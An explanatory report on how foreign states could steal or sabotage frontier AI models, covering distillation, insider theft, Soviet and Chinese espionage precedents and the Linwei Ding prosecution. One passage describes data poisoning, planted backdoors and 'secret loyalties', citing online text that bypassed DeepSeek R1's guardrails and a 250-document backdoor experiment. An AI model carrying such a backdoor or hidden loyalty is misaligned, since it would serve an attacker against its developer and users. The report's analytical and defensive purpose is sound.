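# State-directed theft and sabotage of frontier AI models: how it could work and how it would be detected

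## What there is to steal or damage, and what makes it state-directed

State-directed theft and sabotage of frontier AI models occurs when a foreign government, or someone acting on its behalf, copies or damages the most capable AI systems of the day. RAND, an American research organisation, counts a model as frontier if it was at least as capable as the best existing models when its developer built it. American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, build most of the leading models, and American officials accuse China's government more often than any other.

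*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that China's methods amount to a single coordinated campaign. Beijing denies this. The accusations collected in the paper range from acts that courts have examined to acts that nobody has yet seen happen. To judge the argument, readers need to know what a developer owns that is worth stealing, and what would have to be true for the theft to count as a government's act.

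### How a developer makes a frontier model

The work starts with pretraining. Engineers gather trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), many from the open internet, and filter out junk and duplicates. Training software then runs a network containing a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict the next token repeatedly. After each batch of predictions, the software adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. A run lasts weeks or months on thousands of chips, and the software regularly saves checkpoints, copies of the weights from which the run can resume after a failure.

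A newly pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so staff fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of good answers that people have written or picked. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or a test that checks whether a program works.

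Finally, the company loads the weights onto chips in its data centres and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. Anyone with an account can collect the model's answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. Customers never hold the weights, so copying those takes an insider or a break-in.

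### What each asset is worth to a thief

| Asset | Where it arises | What a thief gains | What the thief must still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement-learning tasks and graders | The labour of collecting, cleaning and expert writing | Chips, code, a training team |
| Code | Every stage | Working software for filtering data and keeping thousands of chips in step | Compatible hardware, people who understand the code |
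| Training methods | Experiments before and between large runs | Knowledge of what works, and of which failures not to repeat | Chips for a full run |
| Weights | Pretraining onward, complete after reinforcement learning | The finished model without the cost of training it | Chips to run it |
| Answers to customers | Serving through the API | Examples for training an imitation | A model of its own to train |
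| Chip and cluster designs | The data centres under every stage | A shorter path to large training centres | Factories that can make the parts |
| Business plans | Management | Warning of releases, prices and chip purchases | All the technology |

Model weights usually rank first among the targets. RAND calls them the "crown jewels" because they are the product of a developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing power, and an attacker can exploit them directly. Mahmood cites an estimate that a single large training run cost as much as $400 million in 2024, and the largest runs have become more expensive since.

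In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, his testimony to a House committee, Mahmood (2026) distinguished weights from trade secrets such as model architectures and training methods. He argued that a thief can use stolen weights at once or fine-tune them for a new purpose, whereas trade secrets often take much more work to use. Weights are therefore more useful for the first few months, but trade secrets may well be more useful over a longer period, because the weights are only one model as it stood on the day of the theft, and a rival needs the methods to build the next one. The methods are also expensive to develop, since by Mahmood's account research and experiments use most of the computing power at many frontier developers. They can leak through conversation as easily as through files. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI over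 a covert recording device, according to a headline in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

Running stolen weights requires chips. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights at one byte each would take up one terabyte. A high-end AI chip has roughly 80 to 300 gigabytes of memory, so a single running copy would need between four and thirteen chips, before any allowance for working memory. A modest laboratory could manage that, but serving millions of users, or running thousands of copies as automated programmers, would require far more chips.

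So a shortage of chips limits how many copies a thief can run far more than whether the thief can run the model at all. China has many chips, though far fewer than the United States. Mahmood cites an estimate that all Chinese entities together own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google. Mint, an Indian newspaper, cites a United Nations report of July 2026 that puts the American share of computing power among the top 500 AI supercomputers at 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15 per cent. On either figure, a Chinese company that stole an American developer's model would struggle to offer it on the same scale as the developer. But the shortage would hardly limit an intelligence agency that wanted a few hundred copies for hacking.

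### Taking and damaging

Theft of this kind is copying, so the developer still has its file but loses exclusive use of it. In poisoning and sabotage, the attacker may obtain nothing, but the victim loses a training run, some months of work, or good reason to trust its own product.

Data poisoning means changing training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Sabotage covers cruder damage, and Mahmood's examples are deleting checkpoints, slipping subtle bugs into training code and taking data centres offline. Theft can benefit an attacker regardless of who else is in the market, but sabotage benefits only an attacker who is in a race with the victim. The motive for sabotage is therefore narrower, though it is easier to imagine between two states that both describe themselves as racing.

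One kind of poisoning has features of both sabotage and theft, because it corrupts a model in a way the attacker can use. The attacker could plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, or a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve someone other than the developer and its users. In either case, the model would work for the attacker while running in someone else's data centre.

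Theft and sabotage also leave different evidence. A stolen file has to cross the developer's network or leave on a device, and the thief may later release a product suspiciously similar to the original. A sabotaged training run can look like an ordinary failure, since large runs fail fairly often for innocent reasons.

### Degrees of state involvement

An act is state-directed if a government ordered it, state-supported if a government helped or rewarded it, and state-tolerated if a government knew of it and did not stop it. Each needs its own proof: for direction, an officer's instructions or payments; for support, money, equipment or a later reward; and for toleration, evidence that officials knew and could have intervened.

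Aviation offers a clear example of state direction. According to Mahmood, the Chinese intelligence officer Yanjun Xu recruited people inside aviation companies between about 2013 and 2018 to obtain engine designs, and coordinated hacking against related firms. A federal jury convicted him in 2021. Many other cases are less clear. Mint describes private contractors and hackers working with professional officers of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, and of other agencies. It also describes businesspeople and ordinary citizens helping under pressure. Liren Lai pleaded guilty in a case about recruiting US Navy personnel for the MSS, and his lawyers wrote that a person in his position "is not free to tell the MSS no".

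Mahmood relies on Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, to conclude that Chinese researchers abroad have little choice but to comply. The law does give Beijing a way to pressure them, but it does not show that an official did so in a particular case.

In its formal accusations in 2026, the US government alleged less state involvement than the word "campaign" suggests. An April White House memo, quoted in PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*, blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China" for distilling American models. That phrase identifies the culprits only by location. A joint advisory in September, quoted in The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*, said Chinese laboratories were distilling models "likely with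 Chinese government awareness", which, if true, amounts to toleration. The Chinese embassy called the April charge "pure slander", and China's Ministry of Commerce called the September one groundless.

### The two offences in American law

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 covers only trade secrets, meaning information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not know it. Section 1831 of the federal criminal code defines the crime of economic espionage. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that his actions would benefit a foreign government, foreign instrumentality or foreign agent. They must also prove that he knowingly stole the secret, or copied, sent or otherwise dealt with it without authorisation.

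The US economic espionage statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1831, forbids altering or destroying a trade secret as well as stealing one, and it also covers attempts. An insider who corrupted a developer's confidential training code for a foreign government could in principle face the same charge as one who copied it. The statute's wording fits planting poisoned text on a public website much less well.

Under the definition in the Justice Department's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four*, a "foreign instrumentality" may be a company that is substantially "owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated" by a foreign government. "Sponsored" is broad and might cover some state-supported companies.

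Section 1832 covers ordinary theft of trade secrets and doesn't require a link to a foreign government. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. Hals's Reuters report, *La condamnation d'un ancien ingénieur de Google pour vol de secrets*, gives the maximum penalties per count as 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine for espionage, and 10 years and $250,000 for theft.

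Under section 1831, a theft can be espionage even if the foreign government that benefits did not sponsor or coordinate it. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria held this in the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, and that he said the benefit could be reputational, strategic or tactical. But he also held that the benefit must go to the government, and that a gain for "China as a country" would not be enough. On that ground he threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions in August 2026, while seven theft convictions stood. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes this as a failure to prove that Ding was working for China, but he could have been guilty of espionage without working for anyone.

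A verdict is an imperfect guide to whether a state directed a theft. Someone who copies secrets for a ministry that never asked for them commits economic espionage, even though no state directed the theft. A courier working for an intelligence officer through a front company, who believes he is helping a start-up, may be guilty only of theft, although a state ordered it.

### The thesis of a coordinated campaign

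The America First Policy Institute, founded by veterans of President Trump's first administration, is a political ally of his. Mahmood directs its work on AI and emerging technology. In his testimony he asked Congress for government offices able "to implement President Trump's AI agenda", though he added that the institute, as a tax-exempt charity, does not support specific legislation. The testimony is advocacy and ends with a list of things for Congress to do, but it is also the strongest single statement of the case. Mahmood claims that Chinese companies imitate American models through distillation, that Chinese operatives steal American AI technology outright, that China may turn to sabotage, and that it is taking steps toward nationalising its AI industry.

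Distillation has the most evidence behind it, though nearly all of that evidence comes from the companies that complain of it. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have each reported such attacks. Mahmood notes that the best Chinese models have consistently trailed the best American ones by a few months since early 2025, and he thinks copying explains this better than independent work would. This argument is weak, because the same gap could appear if Chinese teams read the same papers and reproduced results once somebody had shown them to be possible. Mahmood himself told Congress that it is "hard to estimate" how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI. His evidence on this point also concerns companies and doesn't show that a government ordered the copying. Although he calls the practice illegal, he describes only a breach of the developers' terms of service.

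China's Ministry of Commerce disputes the same point. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry said that the charges have no legal basis, that distillation is a neutral technique commonly used by firms, including American ones, and that some American firms have disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also accused Washington of double standards and of protecting a monopoly. Xinhua's report includes no response from the ministry to the allegation that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts.

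Mahmood documents one completed case of direct theft, Ding's, and one series of attempts, in which OpenAI says a Chinese group sent deceptive emails to its staff. From these he infers that similar campaigns are "no doubt underway". He documents no theft of a frontier model's weights, and cites only a report that insiders believe foreign states steal them regularly. The Ding case, which he offered as proof of collaboration with Chinese intelligence officers, is weaker evidence since the judge's August ruling. Mint notes that China has long denied accusations of espionage and says it is a victim of aggressive American spying.

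Mahmood's claim about sabotage is a projection. He writes that China "may soon" attempt it and that Americans "must assume" it will. His evidence shows that sabotage is feasible. A Western researcher planted text online that ended up in the training data of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and could then get past the model's safety guardrails. A separate experiment found that 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into a model with 13 billion weights. Neither case involved a Chinese attempt on an American developer. Mahmood nevertheless concludes that the available evidence suggests Chinese operatives would succeed, even at planting secret loyalties, which go far beyond a guardrail bypass and which, by his own account, researchers have so far only theorised about.

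On nationalisation, Mahmood cites press reports that the state has paid up to half the power costs of large data centre operators, issued vouchers for computing time, and made DeepSeek researchers hand in their passports. He says only that full nationalisation might happen. It would also be domestic policy, not an attack, so its relevance to his thesis depends on what he expects it to lead to. He writes that state hackers could work alongside a national AI project, and that researchers could inform the state's intelligence priorities and "shop" for the insights they lack. If that integration has yet to happen, so has much of the coordination in his "coordinated campaign".

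## How researchers' needs could become intelligence targets

Mahmood suggests that researchers in a nationalised Chinese industry could "shop" for American insights, but he gives no example from AI. The idea depends on many people each doing their part, though it is easy to picture.

An engineer first has to hit a problem he cannot solve, and then he or his institute has to admit it in writing and ask for help. An official turns the request into a collection requirement, a formal statement of what an intelligence service should obtain, and gives it to a collector who can reach the material. After the collector delivers something, someone who understands the subject has to judge it and report back. This usually leads to a new, more precise request.

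A working chain from researchers to intelligence collectors helps the collectors choose what to steal. A Chinese team whose training runs keep failing needs the forty pages on how an American team fixed the same failure, and might get little from forty thousand other pages. A lot of theft doesn't need this guidance. An employee can copy whatever his login opens and look for a buyer later, and a hacker can take everything on a server.

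### The Soviet request system

The Soviet Union ran a chain of this kind for its defence industry, and Western governments learned about it in detail. The fullest public account is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The Reagan administration published it while pressing for tighter export controls, so the administration had a reason to make the programme look formidable. But many of the figures are estimates that Soviet managers made for their superiors.

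Soviet requests for Western technology started in the design bureaus of twelve industries, from aviation to nuclear weapons, and went up to the Military-Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials as the VPK. The ministers who ran the defence industries sat on the VPK, so they helped approve their own industries' requests. According to the CIA's *Soviet Requirements for Western Technology*, officials ranked each request by how badly a particular weapons programme needed the item and by how many other programmes could use it. The VPK set aside about half a billion rubles a year for purchases, worth roughly $1.4 billion in 1980.

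The orders were specific. In the mid-1970s the Ministry of the Radio Industry, which built large computers, wanted technical documents on three models of IBM's 370 mainframe, along with operating-system data no older than 1974. The VPK gave the job to the KGB and named IBM as the place to look. In the early 1980s the electronics ministry wanted an American machine for testing memory chips. Collectors got one and Soviet engineers copied its design, saving several hundred man-years of work by the American account. Some requirements even named the person who had the documents. Each could also include a budget, such as more than 50,000 rubles (about $140,000) for papers on the space shuttle's control system or more than 200,000 for research on American missile defence.

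The VPK then divided the requirements among the KGB, the GRU (Soviet military intelligence), the East European services, the Ministry of Foreign Trade, the Academy of Sciences and two state committees. Spying was often the fallback, and the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes how the State Committee for Science and Technology looked for an open or legal route and tasked the intelligence services if it found none. The KGB's Directorate T handled its share of the work with about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of whom served abroad in a section called Line X.

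Between 1976 and 1980, Soviet collectors obtained more than 30,000 pieces of hardware and over 400,000 technical documents, and satisfied more than 3,500 requirements. Soviet industry used about half of the hardware and a fifth of the documents to improve its weapons and equipment. Around 90 per cent of the documents were unclassified. The intelligence services and their East European partners met 60 to 70 per cent of the satisfied requirements, but they helped obtain about 90 per cent of the material the Soviets judged most significant. Open collection supplied a far larger share of the documents than of the valuable material.

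The industries then evaluated what they had received. Each year the VPK compiled their assessments into a report on the number of items obtained, the rubles saved and the requirements met, and sent it to the Soviet leadership. The collectors' headquarters also got copies, so KGB managers could see how useful the previous year's stolen material had been. The Soviets estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar saved them about five years of development. The Office of the Secretary of Defense acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate their savings, but still thought the totals were conservative.

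Sources disagree about how often the system delivered. In the early 1980s the VPK issued more than 3,500 requirements a year, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that about a third were satisfied each year. In *The Farewell Dossier*, Weiss, a White House official who read the KGB papers, puts Line X's success rate at two-thirds to three-quarters. The two figures may measure different things, because Weiss counts only Line X and gives no period. Unmet requirements also stayed on the list. If collectors filled a third of those outstanding each year, they would have filled about 70 per cent of a batch after three years.

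Copying had limits even when the theft succeeded. Soviet engineers copied Intel's 8080A microprocessor so closely that they kept a version of its part number. But American analysts expected copying to get harder as chips grew more complex, because an engineer would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they fitted together and master the manufacturing steps. They predicted that the Soviet lag in microelectronics would widen.

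### Farewell and the doctored goods

Some American officials suspected that the Soviet Union was collecting American technology systematically before they could prove it. Weiss recalls a Soviet visitor to Boeing who put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Another delegation got visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island, then asked three days before arriving to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the itinerary. When Weiss and a few colleagues asked the intelligence agencies to investigate, the agencies told them that there was no evidence of a grand design and that this was not usual Soviet practice.

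The evidence came in 1981 from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence codenamed Farewell. He had photographed some 4,000 documents. His job was to evaluate what Directorate T collected, which made him about the best-placed source in the chain, because he could see what everyone had asked for, what they got and what they still lacked. A collector would have known only his own targets. Vetrov also identified more than 200 Line X officers.

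Weiss complains that his opponents had mistaken a lack of evidence for proof that nothing was happening, and he turned out to be right. Someone who believes in a coordinated Chinese campaign against AI developers could make the same complaint today. That would be a fair reply to anyone who claims no campaign exists, but it gives no reason to think one does, since someone with a false suspicion could make the same complaint.

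In January 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the United States fill some of the outstanding Soviet orders with goods that looked genuine on arrival and failed later. Casey liked the idea. By Weiss's account, altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines in a gas pipeline, and defective plans in chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon supplied misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence. Weiss says the Soviets never discovered the operation, but he had argued that it would succeed even if the KGB did, because Soviet engineers would then have to distrust everything Line X had brought them.

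Mikhail Leontyev, a KGB veteran, remembered things differently, telling The Moscow Times in *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast* that the KGB checked its secret purchases thoroughly. If so, some of the doctored goods may never have reached a factory. Weiss took part in the operation and was proud of it, and he gives no Soviet records of the damage.

### The disputed pipeline explosion

The best-known story about the operation is also its weakest part. Thomas Reed, who had served on President Reagan's National Security Council, claimed in a 2004 memoir that the KGB set out to steal pipeline-control software from a Canadian supplier. He wrote that American intelligence altered the software so that, after a delay, it would reset pumps and valves and raise the pressure far beyond what the joints could stand. According to Reed, this caused an explosion visible from space. The Moscow Times'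 *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* reported the claim before the book came out.

Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the Tyumen region in 1982, called Reed's account "rubbish". He knew of one big gas explosion there that year, in April near Tobolsk, and a government commission had blamed the builders for leaving out a bend that would have protected the pipe from temperature changes and the weights that should have held it down in the marsh. The pipe rose and expanded on a warm day, then shrank and snapped at night, and the fire spread to a second pipeline twelve metres away. Nobody was hurt, and crews repaired the damage in a day. Neither pipe belonged to the export line that Reed said the Americans wanted to disrupt.

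The dates weaken Reed's account. His book put the explosion in the summer, according to The Moscow Times, while Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013), which retells his story, puts it around Halloween. By Reed's own account, Reagan approved the sabotage plan only in January 1982. If the CIA caused the April explosion, the Americans would have had only three months to alter the software, let the KGB steal it, and wait for engineers to install it and for the explosion to follow.

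Pchelintsev had an obvious interest in denying that the KGB had blown up its own country's pipeline. But Unredacted, the blog of an American research institute that specialises in obtaining secret government records, had found no primary documents about the explosion and relied largely on Reed. Weiss, who thought up the operation, vouches for the doctored goods, including flawed turbines, but doesn't mention an explosion. The claim that there was one therefore rests on Reed's memoir alone.

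### Aviation and the Jiangsu bureau

The closest Chinese parallel on the public record is the prosecution of Yanjun Xu, an officer in the Jiangsu provincial branch of the MSS. *United States v. Xu* (2024), the Sixth Circuit's decision in his appeal, describes several steps of the process in order. Xu invited engineers from foreign aviation companies to lecture in China. Before each visit, he met local experts from state-owned aviation firms or the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, who learned which technology he wanted. The experts then met the visitor, and afterwards they analysed what the visitor had disclosed, judged its value and worked out what to ask for next.

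In 2017 a man posing as an official of the Nanjing university contacted David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation who specialised in composite fan blades. Zheng lectured there, received $3,500 and met Xu, who was using a false name. By the end of that year the FBI had found Zheng and secured his cooperation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison for Espionage*, Xu asked for "system specification, design process" information in January 2018 and received, from Zheng's account, a two-page company document with a warning label. In February he asked for a list of the files on Zheng's work computer. Belgian police arrested Xu that April when he came to meet Zheng.

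The seized phones contained a photograph of a handwritten note with detailed questions and a diagram about GE's fan blades. The note is the closest thing in the case to a VPK requirement. The court's opinion does not identify who wrote it, and Xu may have been taking notes while an engineer talked. But a career intelligence officer would have struggled to come up with such questions alone.

On appeal, Xu's lawyers argued that the lecture visits of 2013 and 2014 had too little to do with the GE operation to be part of the same conspiracy. The judges disagreed because the indictment alleged a single continuing agreement to steal aviation secrets. They upheld his conviction and 20-year sentence. Jurors did not have to agree on which acts he had carried out. The ruling covers Xu and the people he worked with, and probably shouldn't be read as a finding about Chinese espionage in general. China's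 foreign ministry called the case a fabrication. President Biden released Xu in a prisoner exchange in November 2024.

In 2019 the American security company CrowdStrike made the much larger claim that a hacking campaign between 2010 and 2015, which it tied to the same Jiangsu bureau, had targeted the parts of China's C919 airliner that Chinese manufacturers could not make, above all the engine. It based this on an overlap between the campaign's victims and the C919's foreign suppliers. The overlap is suggestive, more so because the court record on Xu shows that the local experts included people from state-owned aviation firms. But the suppliers include many of the best-known companies in Western aviation, and hackers with no list of needed parts would probably have started with some of the same companies.

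### Contractors, universities and open sources

Other Chinese cases show looser arrangements. In July 2021 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three MSS officers in Hainan province and a hacker at an alleged front company. It alleges thefts between 2011 and 2018 that ranged from submersible technology to infectious-disease research. It also alleges that staff at Chinese universities helped the officers find hackers and linguists, and that people at one Hainan university handled the front company's payroll and gave it a mailing address. In this account universities supplied labour and cover rather than questions for the officers to pursue. All four defendants lived in China, whose government called the accusations a smear.

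The leaked files of i-SOON, a Chinese hacking contractor, suggest an arrangement even less like the VPK. Someone posted hundreds of its internal documents online in February 2024, including contracts, price lists and staff chats. The company worked for police and intelligence offices across China. American prosecutors, who charged eight of its employees in 2025, alleged that it sometimes hacked on request and sometimes broke in on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. China's foreign ministry responded to the leak by saying that it opposes all cyberattacks. When a contractor like this chooses its own targets, it responds to demand by going after the kind of material that sold before.

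Chinese authorities recruit scientists working abroad through talent programmes. Most people who join steal nothing, but the application process also lets a potential supplier of stolen technology make the first approach. Applicants describe what they could bring to China, as Linwei Ding did in his application, and officials decide whether they want it.

China also has a network of institutes whose staff go through foreign papers, patents and conference material for laboratories and ministries, according to William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, researchers at Georgetown University. One of them, the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, dates from 1956. This work is legal, and other countries do it too, but it could help direct theft because people who know the published research well can tell what it leaves out. The VPK similarly identified at least 35 scientific conferences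 in advance as likely sources for particular military problems.

### Article 7 and the limits on travel

Mahmood relies on Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with intelligence work, with the qualification that they do so "in accordance with the law". Article 8 adds that intelligence work must respect people's lawful rights, and Chinese officials complain that foreign critics leave out this article.

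Scholars and lawyers disagree about what China's National Intelligence Law requires. Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese security, argued in 2017 that it went beyond protecting secrets and created duties to help with offensive intelligence work. But lawyers at Zhong Lun, a Chinese firm, told American regulators on behalf of the equipment maker Huawei that the law could not force the company to plant spying tools in its products. Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law, thought this missed the point. He argued that the Chinese authorities can put pressure on a company or a person regardless of the statute, and that no court would reliably protect someone who refused. Jeremy Daum of Yale also questioned the law's importance in his 2024 essay, *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter*.

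Clarke's position seems the most useful here. If he is right, Article 7 adds little to a power Beijing already had. Pressure on a relative in China would be better evidence than Article 7 that a particular engineer had acted under orders. So would a lawyer's account like the one in Liren Lai's case, though defence lawyers have their own reasons to describe a client as powerless. Xu, by contrast, approached Zheng with a lecture invitation and an envelope of cash.

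Beijing has also restricted its own AI researchers. Mahmood sees the reported surrender of passports at DeepSeek both as a step toward nationalisation and as "hoarding talent" to slow America down. China was also restricting foreign travel for the families of AI experts, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg headline carried in UNN's *Britain accuses China of using scientists to spy*. Governments restrict people whose knowledge they fear losing, which suggests that officials regard DeepSeek's work as a national asset. But the restrictions may also make it harder to gather know-how abroad, because a researcher without a passport can't attend a foreign conference and question other researchers informally.

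### Looking for the chain in AI

No requirement list for AI has become public, nor has anything like the handwritten note in Xu's case. The firmest official statement about the MSS and AI researchers is about researchers helping the MSS. The Straits Times' *Britain accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* reports that on 30 September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, named the China General Technology Research Institute as a funder of academic work that improves the MSS's espionage tools. More than 100 academics in Britain had contributed to its projects, on subjects including AI and hidden communication, and MI5 thought that many had done so in good faith. China called the alert "imaginary and purely fabricated" (Stan, 2026, *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’*). If MI5 is right, the MSS already has an institute that talks to AI researchers about technical problems, and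 the same contacts could pass a laboratory's questions to the MSS, though MI5 did not allege that they do.

Mint reports that intelligence officials suspect China of hacking into large data sets around the world partly to train its AI models. If they are right, data that AI researchers need has become an intelligence target. But Mint does not name the officials, any of the data sets or any of the models.

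A Soviet-style system is hard to copy in China's AI industry because many of the developers are private companies in fierce competition. The VPK's customers were state ministries, and the experts who advised Xu came from state-owned firms or a university. A private company that gave the government an honest list of its weaknesses would risk a rival reading the list or receiving the stolen solution. Nationalisation would remove much of that worry, which is the best argument for Mahmood's hypothesis.

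Time is the other difficulty. In the 1970s the Soviets were more than a decade behind in computers and microelectronics, so a document that took two years to steal was still useful when it arrived. The best Chinese AI models trail the American ones by months. If a request took a year to pass through a ministry and produce an answer, the researchers would often have already solved the problem or read the solution in a paper. Directed theft would make more sense for slower problems, such as chip manufacturing or the design of very large data centres, unless officials could cut the whole cycle to a few weeks.

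If such a system exists, question lists would be the clearest sign of it. They would probably surface as the Soviet and Jiangsu ones did, through a defector or a seized phone. A list would be better evidence if it included questions that only someone who had tried and failed would think to ask, such as why a certain kind of training run becomes unstable at a certain size. A request to "send everything on reinforcement learning" would be weak evidence, because anyone who reads the news could have written it.

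A pattern of thefts that follow known gaps is weaker evidence, because almost any stolen AI document fills a gap in somebody's knowledge. An investigator would do better to list beforehand what Chinese laboratories seem to lack, judging by their papers and purchases, and then check the thefts against that list. It would also help to look for organisations that are targeted more than their size would suggest. The Office of the Secretary of Defense compared America's hundred largest defence contractors with the organisations that Soviet requirements named most often. Du Pont ranked 80th by the value of its contracts but 10th on the Soviet list, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ranked 71st and 13th. Thieves who chose targets only by contract value would have had little reason to rank either so high.

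A developer can also plant decoys, which are false documents containing a distinctive mistake that nobody would make independently. If the mistake later appears in a Chinese laboratory's code or technical report, stolen material has probably reached people who build models. This wouldn't show that anyone ordered the theft, because a freelance thief could have taken the file and sold it. To test for an order, the developer could plant several equally accessible decoys, only one of which addresses a problem that Chinese researchers are thought to have. It could then see whether intruders keep choosing that one. The developer would have to keep the decoys away from its own engineers, who might otherwise build on them.

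The most telling response to a decoy would be a follow-up question. In Xu's case the FBI controlled the correspondence, so it could send a harmless document and wait to see what he wanted next. An AI developer that found a compromised employee willing to cooperate could do the same with the FBI's help. If the handler then asked about a mistake planted in the document, somebody who understood the subject must have read it and reported back.

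## Employees who copy, leak or eavesdrop

Yanjun Xu spent months cultivating one GE engineer because the engineer already had a login, a badge and a work-related reason to read about fan blades. Staff at an AI developer have the same kind of access. An insider is a person who misuses legitimate access, and many of the defenses a company builds against hackers do nothing to stop one.

American prosecutors have brought two prominent cases against insiders at AI developers, one over files copied from Google and one over a recording device at OpenAI.

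### From approach to handover

An intelligence officer recruiting an employee may work as Xu did, starting with a paid lecture and then asking for a little more each time. The employee may keep answering for the money or out of worry about relatives back home.

The best-known example from Silicon Valley involves Saudi Arabia and Twitter. Prosecutors accused two Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, of looking up the private details of people who criticised the Saudi government, according to a 2019 complaint described in Courthouse News' *Judge May Free Ex-Twitter Worker in Saudi Spying Case*. Alzabarah allegedly opened the data of 6,000 users in about six months, and Abouammo the data of two. Prosecutors said the Saudis paid Abouammo $300,000 and gave him a luxury watch. His lawyer called the evidence weak, but in 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered Saudi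 agent. Alzabarah had fled to Saudi Arabia. The case involved user information rather than technology, but it shows that a government has been willing to work through a technology company's staff.

Other insiders steal without being recruited. An engineer decides to leave, copies what he thinks will be useful, and only then looks for an employer, investor or talent programme that will value it. Because he has no handler, investigators have no secret meetings to watch or instructions to intercept. If he founds a company and keeps the files on his own laptop, he may never hand them over to anyone.

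The employer has its best chance of noticing a theft between the approach and the handover, when the employee accesses and copies the material. Engineers at large companies can usually open far more than their work requires, because searching old design documents is part of the job, so a thief's reading looks much like everyone else's. Copying is more distinctive because the material eventually has to reach a device or account that the company doesn't control.

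### What people carry in their heads

An employee can leak some of an AI developer's most valuable knowledge without copying any files. A researcher who remembers which mixture of training data worked, and which promising ideas wasted weeks of effort, can explain this in a conversation that leaves no trace in the developer's logs. An outsider would see only that the listener's laboratory had made good decisions.

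Most moves by employees to rival developers are legal. American courts let people take their general skill and experience to a new job but not trade secrets, even memorised ones, and nobody has found a clear way to separate the two. California, where most leading developers are based, refuses to enforce nearly all agreements that forbid an employee to join a rival.

A person can remember an insight about training, but a chip specification is too long and exact to memorize. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, Linwei Ding told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products. He had still copied thousands of pages about them. So a government that wanted training methods might do best to hire people or get them talking, while one that wanted hardware designs would need the documents.

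Eavesdropping is another way to learn what people know. Executives and senior researchers say things in meetings that nobody writes down for months, if ever, and a recorder in the room captures them before there is any file to protect.

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputer files

Google hired Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) is the fullest official account of what prosecutors allege he did next. A jury later convicted him on every count, but the judge overturned half of those convictions.

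From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, Ding copied text from Google's internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. The Department of Justice says this helped him avoid immediate detection. A monitoring system that tracks the movement of known company files would have detected only a new PDF with no history.

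Reports differ widely on how much he took, mostly because they count different things. The first indictment mentioned more than 500 files and the second more than 1,000. By the post-trial hearings, the government's figure was 1,255 documents, or an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Bloomberg Government's figure of over 100 covers the documents that prosecutors said contained Google's proprietary technology.

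Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories. The secrets included the internal specifications of Google's TPUs, the chips it designs for AI work, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They also included details of a custom network card and of Google's systems built on graphics chips it buys. All of this concerned the hardware and software for training and running models, and prosecutors did not accuse Ding of taking a model's weights.

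Less than a month after the first upload, the head of a small Beijing company called Rongshu emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. Ding spent the following winter in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to sell software for managing AI supercomputers. He didn't tell Google about either company. In November 2023 he pitched Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing, and a company document said of Google's platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

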